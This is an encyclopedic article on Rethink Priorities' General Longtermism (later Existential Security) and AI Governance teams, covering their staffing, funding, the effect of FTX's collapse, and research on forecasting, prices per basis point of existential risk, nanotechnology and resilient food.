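# Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism and Existential Security teams

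## How the teams were formed, staffed and funded

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given money and time. Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded it in 2018. A funder had turned down their first request, so they put in $12,500 of their own money and treated the first six months as an experiment (Rethink Priorities, 2022). By late 2022 it had 58 permanent staff working on animal welfare, global health, surveys and the long-term future.

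Two of Rethink Priorities' teams worked on the long-term future. The General Longtermism team, formed in early 2022, looked for large projects to reduce existential risk and for people to start them. It became the Existential Security team in spring 2023, and from December of that year it no longer looked for outside founders by default. The AI Governance and Strategy team did policy research and became a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

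Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are commonly cited as possible causes. Incubation means developing an idea for a project, finding founders for it and supporting them at the start. Others in the movement had already tried this in a pilot, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship. When it ended in December 2020, seven fellows asked for $464,500 for five projects. One of them had accepted a grant of up to $106,000 by the following spring, according to *May 2021* (2021), a grant report by the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for part of the pilot.

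### From a handful of researchers to a department

In 2020 Rethink Priorities spent 8% of its staff time on longtermism and 72% on animal welfare. All of its earlier longtermist work was Luisa Rodriguez's research on nuclear war, and she had left. Rethink Priorities (2020) said it had "restarted" the work with three hires. Linch Zhang had forecast the course of COVID-19 and ranked among the top 100 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. Michael Aird had done research for two longtermist organisations and split his week between Rethink Priorities and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The third was David Reinstein, an economist.

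A year later the longtermist staff was, if anything, smaller. Rethink Priorities' November 2021 staff list places Reinstein under surveys, leaving Aird and Zhang as the longtermist staff. Rethink Priorities (2021) nonetheless put longtermism at 23% of its time that year. Summer fellows probably account for some of that, and the figure is imprecise because the published shares for 2021 add up to 109%.

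Hiring began in earnest in October 2021, with two posts in general longtermism and two in AI governance. Zhang wrote the advertisement for Rethink Priorities (2021) and acknowledged drawbacks, including "no senior longtermist researchers". When a reader asked how much good a new recruit would do, Zhang guessed that one researcher improved funders' decisions by the equivalent of $1–2 million, and put the chance that the organisation's work did net harm above 5%. Aird wasn't sure that directing a dollar to a good cause could be compared with adding a dollar to the total funding available, and reached no firm view.

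These numbers made sense in 2021 because many effective altruists believed they had more money than good places to spend it. They called this the funding overhang, and Rethink Priorities listed helping to solve it among its plans for 2022. The new department expanded on that assumption. Rethink Priorities (2022) reported that summer that longtermism took 27% of staff time in the first half of 2022. Over the full year it took 36%, the same share as animal welfare. The department's headcount rose from three to 19, counting fellows and contractors.

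### Why there were two teams

Before the AI governance team had any staff, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the effective altruism movement's largest funder, wanted research to guide its grants on AI policy. Rethink Priorities made that research the main focus of its longtermist plans for 2022. The rest of the department still had to work out its own direction, and might continue its work on nuclear risk and forecasting or explore something new.

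After finishing other research in autumn 2021, Zhang was uneasy about moving straight into AI governance and, with the managers' approval, spent time brainstorming and writing to people about "weird ideas" instead. By the time Rethink Priorities (2022) advertised its spring vacancies, the two teams had separate roles. AI Governance and Strategy would study how AI might develop and what grantmakers and policymakers should do to reduce extreme risks. General Longtermism would help to create "megaprojects", meaning projects able to spend very large sums well, and would try to clarify which intermediate goals longtermists should pursue.

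Rethink Priorities' leaders decided to start projects as well as do research because they thought something other than research was often scarcer. In their view, some of the most promising opportunities had no organisation that could take the money. Rethink Priorities also had a strong operations staff. It set up a Special Projects team in 2022, at Zhang's urging, to handle legal, financial and hiring matters for new and outside projects.

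### The General Longtermism team's first year

Zhang led the team from January 2022. In February, Renan Araujo joined as a researcher, Ben Snodin as a senior researcher and Max Räuker as a research fellow. Räuker left in May to work on AI governance. Marie Buhl joined as a research assistant in August, and three more fellows, Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien, followed in September. The junior posts paid between $63,000 and $67,000 a year, and the fellowships lasted three to five months. At the end of November the team had seven members, of whom three were temporary and four had been there for less than four months.

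According to Zhang's review of the year for Rethink Priorities, the team used about 54.5 months of full-time research work from 1 January to 30 November 2022, an average of just under five full-time people. It spent about $721,000, including $542,000 in direct costs, mostly pay, and $179,000 for its share of operations. That comes to roughly $13,200 per full-time month of research, or about $159,000 per full-time year.

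The 54.5 months overstate the researchers' own time, which was about 48 months if everyone worked full time from the month they joined. Most of the difference is probably executives' time, since the organisation counts part of that time as research work in its internal accounts.

General Longtermism was also the cheaper part of the department. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $7.5 million in 2022, and it divided its money among causes in much the same proportions as its time. Longtermism's 36% share would therefore be about $2.7 million, and the team would have cost about a quarter of that.

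### Who paid

The table lists the grants to Rethink Priorities that funders tied to longtermist work, plus two that they did not. Most details come from the funders' own pages. The date of the hardware grant comes from *Rethink Priorities — AI Governance Research (2023)* in Longterm Wiki's database of grants, and the global health grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research Assistant and Expenses*. The date of the last grant comes from Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2024).

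| Date | Amount | Funder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | $70,000 | Long-Term Future Fund | Longtermist research on global security, forecasting and public communication |
| July 2021 | $612,185 | Open Philanthropy | Contract for AI governance research (amount updated March 2022) |
| March 2022 | $2,728,319 | Open Philanthropy | Two years of expanded AI governance research |
| July 2022 | $120,000 | Open Philanthropy, as listed by Longterm Wiki | Global health: a research assistant and expenses |
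| April 2023 | $154,801 | Open Philanthropy | AI governance research on hardware security features |
| January 2024 | $2,100,000 | Open Philanthropy | Research programmes across several causes, including Existential Security, plus IAPS |

The first grant was small and based mainly on the people involved. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the proposed topics were so scattered that she evaluated the group as she would several independent researchers. She liked Zhang's forecasting record but had not seen any major written work by Zhang. She was most enthusiastic about polling to learn how to talk to the public about longtermism. The fund paid a quarter of what Rethink Priorities had asked for, which puts the request at about $280,000.

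Open Philanthropy's three grants for AI governance total almost $3.5 million. None of that was for General Longtermism, and the $70,000 came before the team existed. The 2024 grant names Existential Security as one of several programmes it funds, alongside animal welfare and global health, so only part of the $2.1 million is longtermist funding.

It is unclear who funded General Longtermism in 2022, because Zhang's review gives the team's total spending without dividing it by funder. Rethink Priorities as a whole drew on Open Philanthropy, individual donors and several funds. These included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave the organisation general support, and the FTX Future Fund. Rethink Priorities said it had set up General Longtermism "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund".

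### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out to earn as much as possible to give it away. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it wanted to fund many projects quickly and to make "bold and decisive tests" of highly scalable ways of giving, which suited a team looking for projects that could absorb very large sums.

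In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX could not repay. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and its collapse ended the Future Fund.

While working at Rethink Priorities, Zhang had also been a regranter for the Future Fund, someone it trusted to recommend grants, and had recommended 16 grants to ten people and groups. The moral and legal status of those grants was now very uncertain. Zhang tried to reach every recipient and wrote of feeling "rather sorry" about the trouble caused.

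In the review of the year, Zhang estimated that the total money available to effective altruism had fallen to roughly a quarter of its January level. FTX's collapse was only part of the reason. Technology shares had also dropped sharply, and much of the movement's remaining money depended on them because Open Philanthropy's main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Zhang acknowledged that the estimate was an impression, not based on detailed modelling or on asking the large funders. But even a much smaller fall would have undercut a plan that relied on there being too much money.

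The team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023. Rethink Priorities as a whole had reserves, but expected to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found other donors. It estimated that it needed to raise another $3.4 million to keep the longtermism department at its existing size through 2023 and end the year with 18 months of reserves.

### A new leader and a new name

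Zhang saw two leading options for 2023. The team could keep looking for new longtermist projects, though smaller ones, or merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team. Its members spent about three months on the question, and all of them put helping to launch projects first.

By then Zhang was stepping down as the team's manager. Zhang explained why in a comment on the new strategy, which Rethink Priorities (2023) published in May. According to the comment, Zhang had never really wanted to be a manager, but took the job because effective altruism seemed short of managers and the team looked able to do important work. Zhang was not an unusually good fit for the role and did not enjoy it. Health problems and other personal matters then reduced the time available, and the team decided that Zhang would do more good on work that required fewer and less regular hours. Nothing in the comment suggests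 that the FTX losses or a quarrel over direction forced the change.

Snodin took over and was the main author of the strategy. From mid-May he had Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araujo to help carry it out. Zhang stayed on with a separate research agenda. Snodin does not list Williamson or O'Brien, two of the autumn's fellows.

The team adopted its new name only weeks before the strategy came out. Snodin called "Existential Security" slightly more descriptive than "General Longtermism" and closer to the team's work on reducing existential risk. He hoped to expand the team later in the year, but said funding was the main obstacle to hiring.

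### From AI governance team to think tank

When General Longtermism changed its name, the AI Governance and Strategy team was still part of Rethink Priorities, and Snodin's strategy describes both as teams within the Longtermism department. The AI team was larger and had grown to 12 people by late 2022, including fellows and contractors. Its priorities came partly from Open Philanthropy and partly from its own judgement.

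Its projects were closer to ordinary policy research than General Longtermism's were. Abi Olvera compiled a database of AI policy proposals that the US government could adopt in the near or medium term. Ben Cottier studied how AI technologies spread between developers, and how fast. Shaun Ee drew up 15 to 20 measures for protecting high-stakes AI systems in overlapping layers, so that if one layer failed, the others might still prevent a disaster. After leaving General Longtermism, Räuker worked on a survey of experts about intermediate goals for AI governance. The team developed the survey with Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who had investigated its first contract. Colleagues looked at ways to monitor who owns advanced chips and at possible safety agreements between the US and China. The team also ran a retreat for about 35 researchers and practitioners in AI strategy. Much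 of its output stayed private because clients had commissioned it or because publishing it might have been risky.

IAPS launched in the autumn of 2023. *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (kierangreig, 2023), a review dated 15 November, lists the launch among the year's main developments and says that IAPS grew out of the AI Governance and Strategy team. It puts AI at 23% of the organisation's resources for 2023 and existential security at 10%. Based on planned spending of $11.4 million, that is about $2.6 million for AI and $1.1 million for existential security.

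IAPS kept some ties to Rethink Priorities at first. Wildeford told a reader in May 2024 that the former team was working under a "new banner", and that Rethink Priorities still helped such groups with fundraising, communications and strategy through its Special Projects programme. But IAPS could now attract large grants in its own name. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (January 2024)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $3,011,895 for it that January, a figure updated in July. Another $828,049 followed in April for salaries, running costs and training researchers. Together the two grants exceeded everything Open Philanthropy had earmarked for AI governance at Rethink Priorities since 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024) describes IAPS as a think tank that studies AI policy and standards,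 international governance, and compute governance (control over the chips and data centres that AI needs).

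## Research on forecasting, the price of reducing risk, and nanotechnology

Some of the General Longtermism team's research in 2022 had little to do with finding projects. Zhang, the forecaster who led the team, wanted to know whether predictions a few months ahead could help prevent an existential catastrophe. Snodin brought an unfinished nanotechnology study from his previous job. Zhang had also been asking how much money a given reduction in existential risk is worth, which gave the team a rough test for its project ideas.

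### Can forecasts of the near future help?

Most forecasters in effective altruism work on questions about the next week to three years, but people who explain why forecasting matters for the long-term future mostly appeal to predictions more than ten years ahead. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, Zhang (2022) argued that short-range forecasts could reduce existential risk by giving people a few weeks' notice of a crisis, even if long-range forecasting never improves.

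In the case of a pandemic, forecasters keep a running estimate of the chance that an existentially threatening disease will appear in the next month or year. If the estimate crosses a threshold they set beforehand, they alert those who can move money and staff, such as Open Philanthropy, and keep revising the estimate as news comes in. Zhang tentatively defined such a disease as one that has no cure, kills everyone who catches it, spreads from each case to more than four others and has already infected over 1,000 people. At that rate, five more rounds of transmission would produce over a million new cases, so two or three weeks could matter a great deal. Zhang expected many effective altruists to drop their other work, and some to go into isolation or try to warn friends in government.

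AI was a less clear case, because nobody knew which events would show that a critical moment was close. Zhang hoped researchers would be much less confused about this within ten years, and wanted a large forecasting organisation, the early warning centre of the title, to be ready by then.

The weakest step is turning warnings into useful action. Zhang admitted that effective altruists had "mostly squandered" their foresight in earlier crises. Many took COVID-19 seriously early, and some bought masks and food, but few did much to slow the disease. Some foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but nobody planned to evacuate effective altruists from Ukraine until the war had begun.

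A reader asked which actions early notice would make possible and how valuable they would be. Zhang agreed that the original title overstated what one extended hypothetical example could show, and changed it. Zhang also paid Sage, a forecasting consultancy, to turn the argument's main uncertainties into questions that forecasters could answer. Sage wrote some, but Zhang never got around to reviewing them.

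In a discussion of *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024), a pitch for a team that combines forecasting with emergency response, another reader listed three things that must happen for such a team to help. A foreseeable kind of catastrophe has to be on its way, the forecasters have to spot it, and someone then has to prevent it or limit the damage. These probabilities multiply, so if people with a timely warning can stop only one such catastrophe in twenty, even perfect forecasting cuts the risk by at most 5%. Zhang's claim therefore seems right in the weaker form that short-range forecasts can help when somebody has already worked out what to do with them.

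In a companion piece, Zhang suggested other uses for forecasting, including two that don't depend on acting fast in a crisis: improving grantmaking by checking predictions against results, and using tournaments to train and select talented people.

### What a basis point is worth

In November 2021, shortly before the team formed, Zhang asked other effective altruists how much money the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so this would mean lowering the probability of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%, for example.

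A price per basis point of existential risk reduction can rule out whole fields of work. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If reducing risk by one basis point is worth $100 million, then removing the asteroid risk entirely is worth $1 million, and there is little reason to study interventions that cost more. Ord puts the risk from climate change at about one in 1,000, or ten basis points, so removing it would be worth $1 billion.

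One way to assess the $100 million figure is to start with the people alive now. Lowering the chance of losing 7 billion people by 0.01 percentage points saves 700,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 each, roughly what the most cost-effective charities spend to save a life, that comes to $3.5 billion, before counting future generations.

The $3.5 billion figure is an estimate of what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, and it would be a poor spending rule. At that price, the $50 billion or so that some people thought the movement had in 2021 would buy about 14 basis points. Ord estimates total existential risk this century at one in six, or nearly 1,700 basis points. If there are cheaper ways to reduce risk, a funder should use those first, so the useful price is what the same reduction would cost elsewhere.

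A friend of Zhang's estimated that price by dividing all the movement's money by all the remaining risk. With the figures above, this gives about $30 million per basis point. That is an average, and it assumes that the money could eliminate the risk completely. Funders should take the best opportunities first, so the next basis point should cost more than the average, and the friend adjusted for this.

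Zhang started with a project, which Zhang would not name, that people had recently changed their minds about funding, and inferred that its cost per basis point was near the limit of what was worth paying. Zhang then adjusted for probably being too optimistic about the project and for money that the movement might receive later. Zhang concluded that funders should feel comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point when they had a robust estimate, and perhaps $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding a project but still thought it worth some research and seed money. Other people's answers ranged from about $50 million to $1 billion.

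When the team assessed project ideas in autumn 2022, its median bar was a maximum cost of $500 million per basis point of risk reduced, and its stricter bar was $100 million.

A hypothetical project costs $60 million and addresses a danger with a 0.2% chance, or 20 basis points, of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The project has a 15% chance of success, which would remove a tenth of the danger, or two basis points. The expected reduction is 0.3 basis points, so the price is $200 million per basis point. At that price, the project passes the median bar but fails the strict one. But the tenth and the 15% are guesses. If both are half as large, the price rises to $800 million per basis point and the project fails both tests. Real estimates were even less stable. The team's figure for pilots of food production in a nuclear winter was $260 million, with a 70% interval from $2.2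 million to $2.7 billion.

No experiment can settle such guesses. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that a randomised trial would need many copies of the world. The paper recommends looking at intermediate results and lowering an estimate for every extra person or step that success depends on.

The right price also depends on how much money is available. After FTX collapsed, the team warned that its bar was probably out of date. Zhang's impression was that the movement had only a quarter of the money it had before. If the median bar had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped to $125 million, and the hypothetical project would not have met it.

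Measuring cost in dollars also leaves out people's time, which can matter more than the money in a small project. Zhang imagined spending $100,000 to remove a tenth of the asteroid risk. That works out at exactly $100 million per basis point, assuming that finding, checking and overseeing the project costs nothing.

A deeper problem is that basis points of risk reduction differ in value. If civilisation faces a 0.02% risk every year, permanently halving it raises the expected time to catastrophe from 5,000 years to 10,000. Cutting an annual risk of 50.1% by the same 0.01 percentage points adds about three and a half hours. Some projects may also increase risk by accident, and a single expected figure can hide this.

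Colleagues at Rethink Priorities outside the team provided some support for the median bar in 2023. They calculated that, to do ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, counting only people in the next few generations, a project would have to achieve about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or roughly $670 million per basis point. Still, Zhang had warned in September 2022 that the original numbers were off the cuff, and worried that other people would base large decisions on them.

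### Snodin's case for nanotechnology research

Snodin has a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology from Oxford. He began studying nanotechnology strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute and finished at Rethink Priorities, after about nine months of full-time work over 20 months. He published the result in May 2022 as *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*.

Atomically precise manufacturing means using tiny machines to assemble molecules into products whose atoms are exactly where the design puts them. Its simplest form exists in nature, where molecular machines inside cells, called ribosomes, join amino acids into proteins. The engineer Eric Drexler, who originated the idea, imagined a far more powerful version in which a factory of stiff, fast nanoscale machines feeds its products into progressively larger assemblers until the output is the size of a laptop or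 bigger.

Under Snodin's threshold, such a factory would matter only if it could make a wide range of complex, very high-performance goods for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and if each kilogram of machinery could produce a kilogram of goods within three days. He used "advanced nanotechnology" to mean any technology that relies on nanoscale machinery and roughly matches those capabilities, whether or not it works as Drexler imagined. Most of what people call nanotechnology today, such as carbon nanotubes, is only loosely related.

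The dangers come mainly from being able to make almost anything cheaply. Ordinary people might gain the means to build nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, and states might develop weapons worse than any they have now. Self-replicating machines might turn the world into copies of themselves, a scenario known as "grey goo". Better computers could also bring powerful AI sooner. On the other hand, states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation, and communities cut off by a disaster might manufacture their own medicines. Snodin didn't know whether the technology would be good or bad overall, so he opposed speeding it up and worried that publicity could do so by accident.

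He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at 20–70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4–5%. He called the second number "very made up and not stable". It is the sum of two guesses, one for the case where transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) comes first and one for the case where it doesn't.

- **Without transformative AI first:** 1–2%.
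- **After transformative AI:** about 3%, from a 16% chance of such AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible and a 40% chance that it then follows before 2040.

The second guess depends heavily on views about AI. Someone who thought transformative AI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and kept the other two numbers would get 12%. But Snodin's case for research rests mostly on the 1–2%, because he thought that planning now would probably be much less useful if transformative AI arrived first.

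He argued that the stakes were high and that hardly anyone was working on the problem, perhaps half a full-time person at most among longtermists over the previous five years. He wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on it within three years. They could forecast progress, watch for warning signs and work out what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032. He expected development to be long and visible, which is a reason to wait, but thought some of the groundwork might take years and have to happen in sequence. For a new researcher equally suited to nanotechnology, AI and biological risk, he would have ranked nanotechnology slightly behind the other two.

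### Doubts about feasibility

Seven years earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) had found no scientific consensus that the technology could work. The investigation was brief and consisted mainly of conversations with five people, including Drexler. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the report, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler.

The expert reviews that Open Philanthropy consulted were inconclusive or dismissive. A US National Academy of Sciences committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think the calculations could reliably predict what future factories would do. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though it may have been addressing an older and more ambitious version of the idea. The physicist Richard Jones doubted that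 engineers could get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard ones Drexler wanted. Another physicist, Philip Moriarty, thought the method would work for only a limited range of materials.

Open Philanthropy suspected that policy research might achieve little until scientists agreed more about whether the technology was feasible. The people it interviewed thought a close observer would be very unlikely to miss a sudden advance. Snodin agreed that there would probably be warning signs, so the disagreement is largely about how much useful work anyone can do before they appear.

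A sceptical reader of Snodin's article put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 below one in 10,000. The reader argued that no existing research programme led to it and that getting there would take several breakthroughs in a row from a small number of researchers. Some of the best tiny bearings that scientists had tested also seemed to have far more friction than Drexler had calculated. The reader did not think the lack of published rebuttals meant much, because a scientist who decides the idea is hopeless has little to gain by writing a paper about it.

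Snodin replied that 99.99% confidence is hard to reach on any such question, and that AI might speed up the science even if it wasn't transformative. He still counted the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence. A probability of one in 10,000 would be at least 100 times smaller than the 1–2% his case relied on. He said a convincing argument for the lower number would be valuable, and that he might support someone who wanted to make it. By contrast, a reader who had worked at a relevant startup thought that about a billion dollars and an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could probably develop the technology in under ten years, but saw no obvious reason for anyone to pay for it.

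### What became of the work

The article's most visible effect was on career advice. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (Hilton, 2022), a July profile for the high-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, repeated Snodin's estimates of 4–5% and 20–70%. The profile drew largely on Snodin's article and Open Philanthropy's investigation. 80,000 Hours first called the problem "potentially top depending on fit" and now labels it "sometimes recommended". It thinks at least two or three people should work on the problem full time, which is more than Snodin asked for. It repeated his warning that the 2040 figure was unstable, but had no independent estimate to compare with it.

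That November, Snodin's *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources* announced a reading list that he and Marie Buhl had compiled for people considering entering the field. It has more than 40 articles, sorted by relevance to newcomers.

Snodin wrote in the article that he expected to spend about a quarter of the next year on nanotechnology, with perhaps an even chance of spending hardly any time on it. By 2023 he was leading the Existential Security team, and he listed his nanotechnology research under previous work in his online profile.

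Shvydun, Bristot and Sato wrote *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) during a fellowship with the organisation Non-Trivial. They cite Snodin and thank Drexler for a conversation that changed the direction of their project. But they complain that earlier writing dwelt on extreme scenarios and neglected existing technologies. Much of their paper surveys these technologies, including folded DNA for delivering drugs and circuits built atom by atom. They leave detailed policy for when the technology is more advanced. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* goes through Drexler's 1992 book chapter by chapter and adds a plan for experiments. It is more relevant to whether the machines could work than to how to prepare for them. There is no sign that the two or three part-time strategists Snodin hoped for ever started work.

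## Choosing projects from hundreds of ideas

The General Longtermism team began 2022 looking for megaprojects. In effective altruism, the word usually means a project that could use $100 million or more a year, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Megaprojects* entry. The team wanted larger projects that could spend hundreds of millions.

### Why very large projects appealed

Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, argued in 2015 that money for effective altruism was growing faster than the number of people interested in it. He later wondered whether the trend was reversing, because no new donor as large as Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had come along. Then investments rose sharply and FTX created a second fortune. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd judged that the surplus of money was larger than in 2015, both in dollars and relative to the number of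 people.

The next month, Todd (2021) pointed out in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'* that most of the movement's projects could use only about $10 million a year. He argued that three megaprojects would do more good than ten medium-sized projects, even if they were a third less cost-effective. Ten projects at $10 million each cost $100 million. Three at $100 million each cost $300 million and, at two-thirds of the cost-effectiveness, do as much good as $200 million spent on medium-sized projects. That is twice the good for three times the money, so it makes sense only if the extra money would otherwise go unspent.

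One objection was that most of the movement's organisations do research or advocacy, which is hard to expand to $100 million a year. *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* makes this case and advises would-be founders to learn to run large operations in industry or government. At General Longtermism's cost of about $159,000 per full-time year of research, $100 million would pay for nearly 630 researchers for a year, more than ten times the permanent staff of Rethink Priorities.

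Other people pointed out that very large construction and software projects often fail, partly because they are hard to build in stages. The usual reply was that a charity could start small and grow into a megaproject.

In *EA megaprojects continued*, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested comparing each megaproject idea with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and can absorb very large donations. They didn't expect every idea on their own list to beat it. Max Räuker, one of the list's five contributors, later joined General Longtermism.

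The team had drifted towards smaller projects before FTX collapsed. In the review of the year for Rethink Priorities, Zhang wrote that cost-effective small projects had been much easier to find than large ones. Some team members also preferred them, and people outside the team had criticised the "megaproject" label. By then the team was actually focusing on "somewhat scalable" projects that could begin with a cheap pilot. After losing FTX's money, it was unlikely to return to its original plan. Zhang had long been keen on shelters where people could survive a catastrophe, but now thought that building them was not worth the cost, partly because there was less money and advanced AI seemed likely to arrive fairly soon.

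### From a few hundred ideas to 13 short studies

The team collected a few hundred ideas in 2022, mostly from existing lists and conversations with experts. It then removed duplicates and anything that seemed vague, weak or impossible to scale up, which left just over 100. Removing ideas that couldn't scale up suited the original search for megaprojects better than the team's growing preference for small projects.

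To compare the rest, the team built a weighted factor model, a scoring table that rates every idea on the same criteria and combines the ratings using fixed weights. There were five criteria:

- how much good the project could do at scale
- how feasible it was
- how much harm it might cause
- how well it suited the team
- how much it would cost

Changing the weights can change which idea ranks higher. Suppose impact counts for 40% of the total and the other four criteria for 15% each. An idea with 5 points for impact and 3 for everything else gets 3.8, while an idea with 3 for impact and 4 for everything else gets 3.6. With equal weights, the first idea gets 3.4 and the second 3.8.

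Zhang started the model and found it hard to do well. Räuker and Renan Araujo continued it, and Araujo finished it with Marie Buhl. Buhl and Araujo did most of the scoring and worked quickly. Zhang said the actual process was messier than the orderly sequence of steps suggests.

The scores helped the team choose subjects for "speedruns", its name for studies of a single idea done in about 10 to 15 hours. It also picked ideas that the scorers disagreed on, that interested a researcher or that needed a quick decision. Fellows or research assistants in their first few months wrote the studies, with no expertise in the subject. Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, the introduction to the series, says the studies were partly meant as training. The team preferred to understand many projects passably than a few well.

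The team had planned more than 20 speedruns and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed. It then stopped to reconsider its plans, and later prepared only three for publication. Studies of organisations to audit AI companies and to support whistleblowers stayed private. One on manuals for restarting civilisation was not published because it would have taken too long to prepare. Promise was not one of the criteria for publication, so the published studies are a poor guide to which ideas the team liked best.

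### The longer studies

Some ideas received more work, such as using ultraviolet light to kill germs in indoor air, which could slow a pandemic. Jam Kraprayoon looked into this and found the case for it reasonably convincing. With the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, he produced a report on indoor air and existential biological risk, including recommendations for funders, and sent comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency. He also worked with Rethink Priorities' survey team to find out what Americans thought of the technology.

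In April, months before the speedruns, Räuker had studied how people enter AI safety research. After getting comments from researchers in the field, Räuker came up with two recruitment schemes that seemed possible to test. Räuker then moved to AI governance, and nobody else took on the schemes. Zhang was still fairly excited about them but needed someone to champion a pilot.

Buhl's work on independent researchers began as a speedrun. Many researchers in effective altruism live on individual grants, without colleagues or an employer. Buhl compared an open-ended fellowship for people starting out or changing careers with an organisation that would give grant recipients an institutional home and continuing support. She thought the area was promising and was still talking to possible founders and users at the end of the year.

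### Buhl's estimate for resilient food

After a large nuclear war, smoke could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Resilient foods are those people could still produce in such conditions, such as seaweed, protein from leaves and crops in simple greenhouses. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) had identified many candidates, but there had been few real tests of how quickly anyone could produce them in bulk. In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on food production in a nuclear winter, Buhl examined the case for a series of increasingly large pilots.

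She expected the pilots to help mainly by changing what governments did. A successful test might persuade a government to prepare a plan, or expose problems in time to fix them. After a war, the plan would make the famine shorter and less severe. People would then have less reason to fight over food, and civilisation would be less likely to collapse. Buhl counted only the effect on existential risk and left out lives saved during the famine.

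| Input | Buhl's figure | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from nuclear war this century | 0.18% | 18 basis points |
| Share of that risk removed if the pilots succeed | 5–30% | 17.5% |
| Chance that the pilots succeed | 15–60% | 37.5% |
| Cost of the pilots | $10–100 million | $55 million |

The second and third rows are Buhl's intuitions. Multiplying the first three midpoints gives an expected reduction of about 1.2 basis points, which at $55 million is roughly $47 million per basis point. Her published result was $260 million, more than five times as high, though its 70% interval includes both figures. The lower figure would pass the team's strict bar of $100 million per basis point, while the published one passes only its median bar of $500 million.

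The gap probably comes from how Buhl combined the numbers. She used Guesstimate, a tool that repeatedly draws random values from each range. The 0.18% also depends on wide ranges. She put the chance of a major nuclear war this century at 5–26%, and the chance that such a war would lead to an existential catastrophe at 0.12–2%. The 5% is Toby Ord's estimate, and the 26% comes from extending Luisa Rodriguez's annual figure for a US–Russia war to 78 years.

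Multiplying the low ends gives a risk of 0.006%. If the other inputs stay at their midpoints, a basis point then costs about $1.4 billion. Multiplying the high ends gives a risk of 0.52% and a cost of about $16 million. Low-risk draws therefore raise the average cost far more than high-risk draws lower it.

The output also changed whenever Buhl refreshed the page and was sometimes negative, which none of her stated ranges allows. She took the median of 11 refreshes, leaving out the negative ones, and warned that the model probably contained errors.

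She thought somebody should probably run the pilots, but advised Rethink Priorities against incubating an organisation to run them. ALLFED already planned more pilots if it could raise the money, and a team at Penn State had about $3 million from Open Philanthropy for related research. A new founder might do better to join one of them. Buhl was also less confident that food shortages cause existential catastrophes than that pandemics do. In her previous speedrun, she had estimated that cheap, highly protective pandemic equipment would be about ten times as cost-effective. She gave resilient food only about a 10% chance of being among the ten best ideas on the team's list, even ignoring whether it suited Rethink Priorities.

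### Two disagreements about food

ALLFED's estimates of its own cost-effectiveness were about 100 times as favourable as Buhl's. *Long term cost effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) reported at least 84% confidence that money for resilient foods did more for the long-term future than money for AI safety.

Most of the difference came from estimates of how dangerous nuclear war is. ALLFED's paper, which drew on a survey of researchers, put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe at 1–90%, against Buhl's 0.12–2%. She suspected that the respondents had considered every effect of a war, while she had considered only hunger. ALLFED was also perhaps two to five times as optimistic about how much such projects would help. The two ranges for nuclear war overlap between 1% and 2%, so the 100-fold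 gap depends heavily on the much higher values some researchers gave. The comparison is also between ALLFED's whole programme and a single set of pilots.

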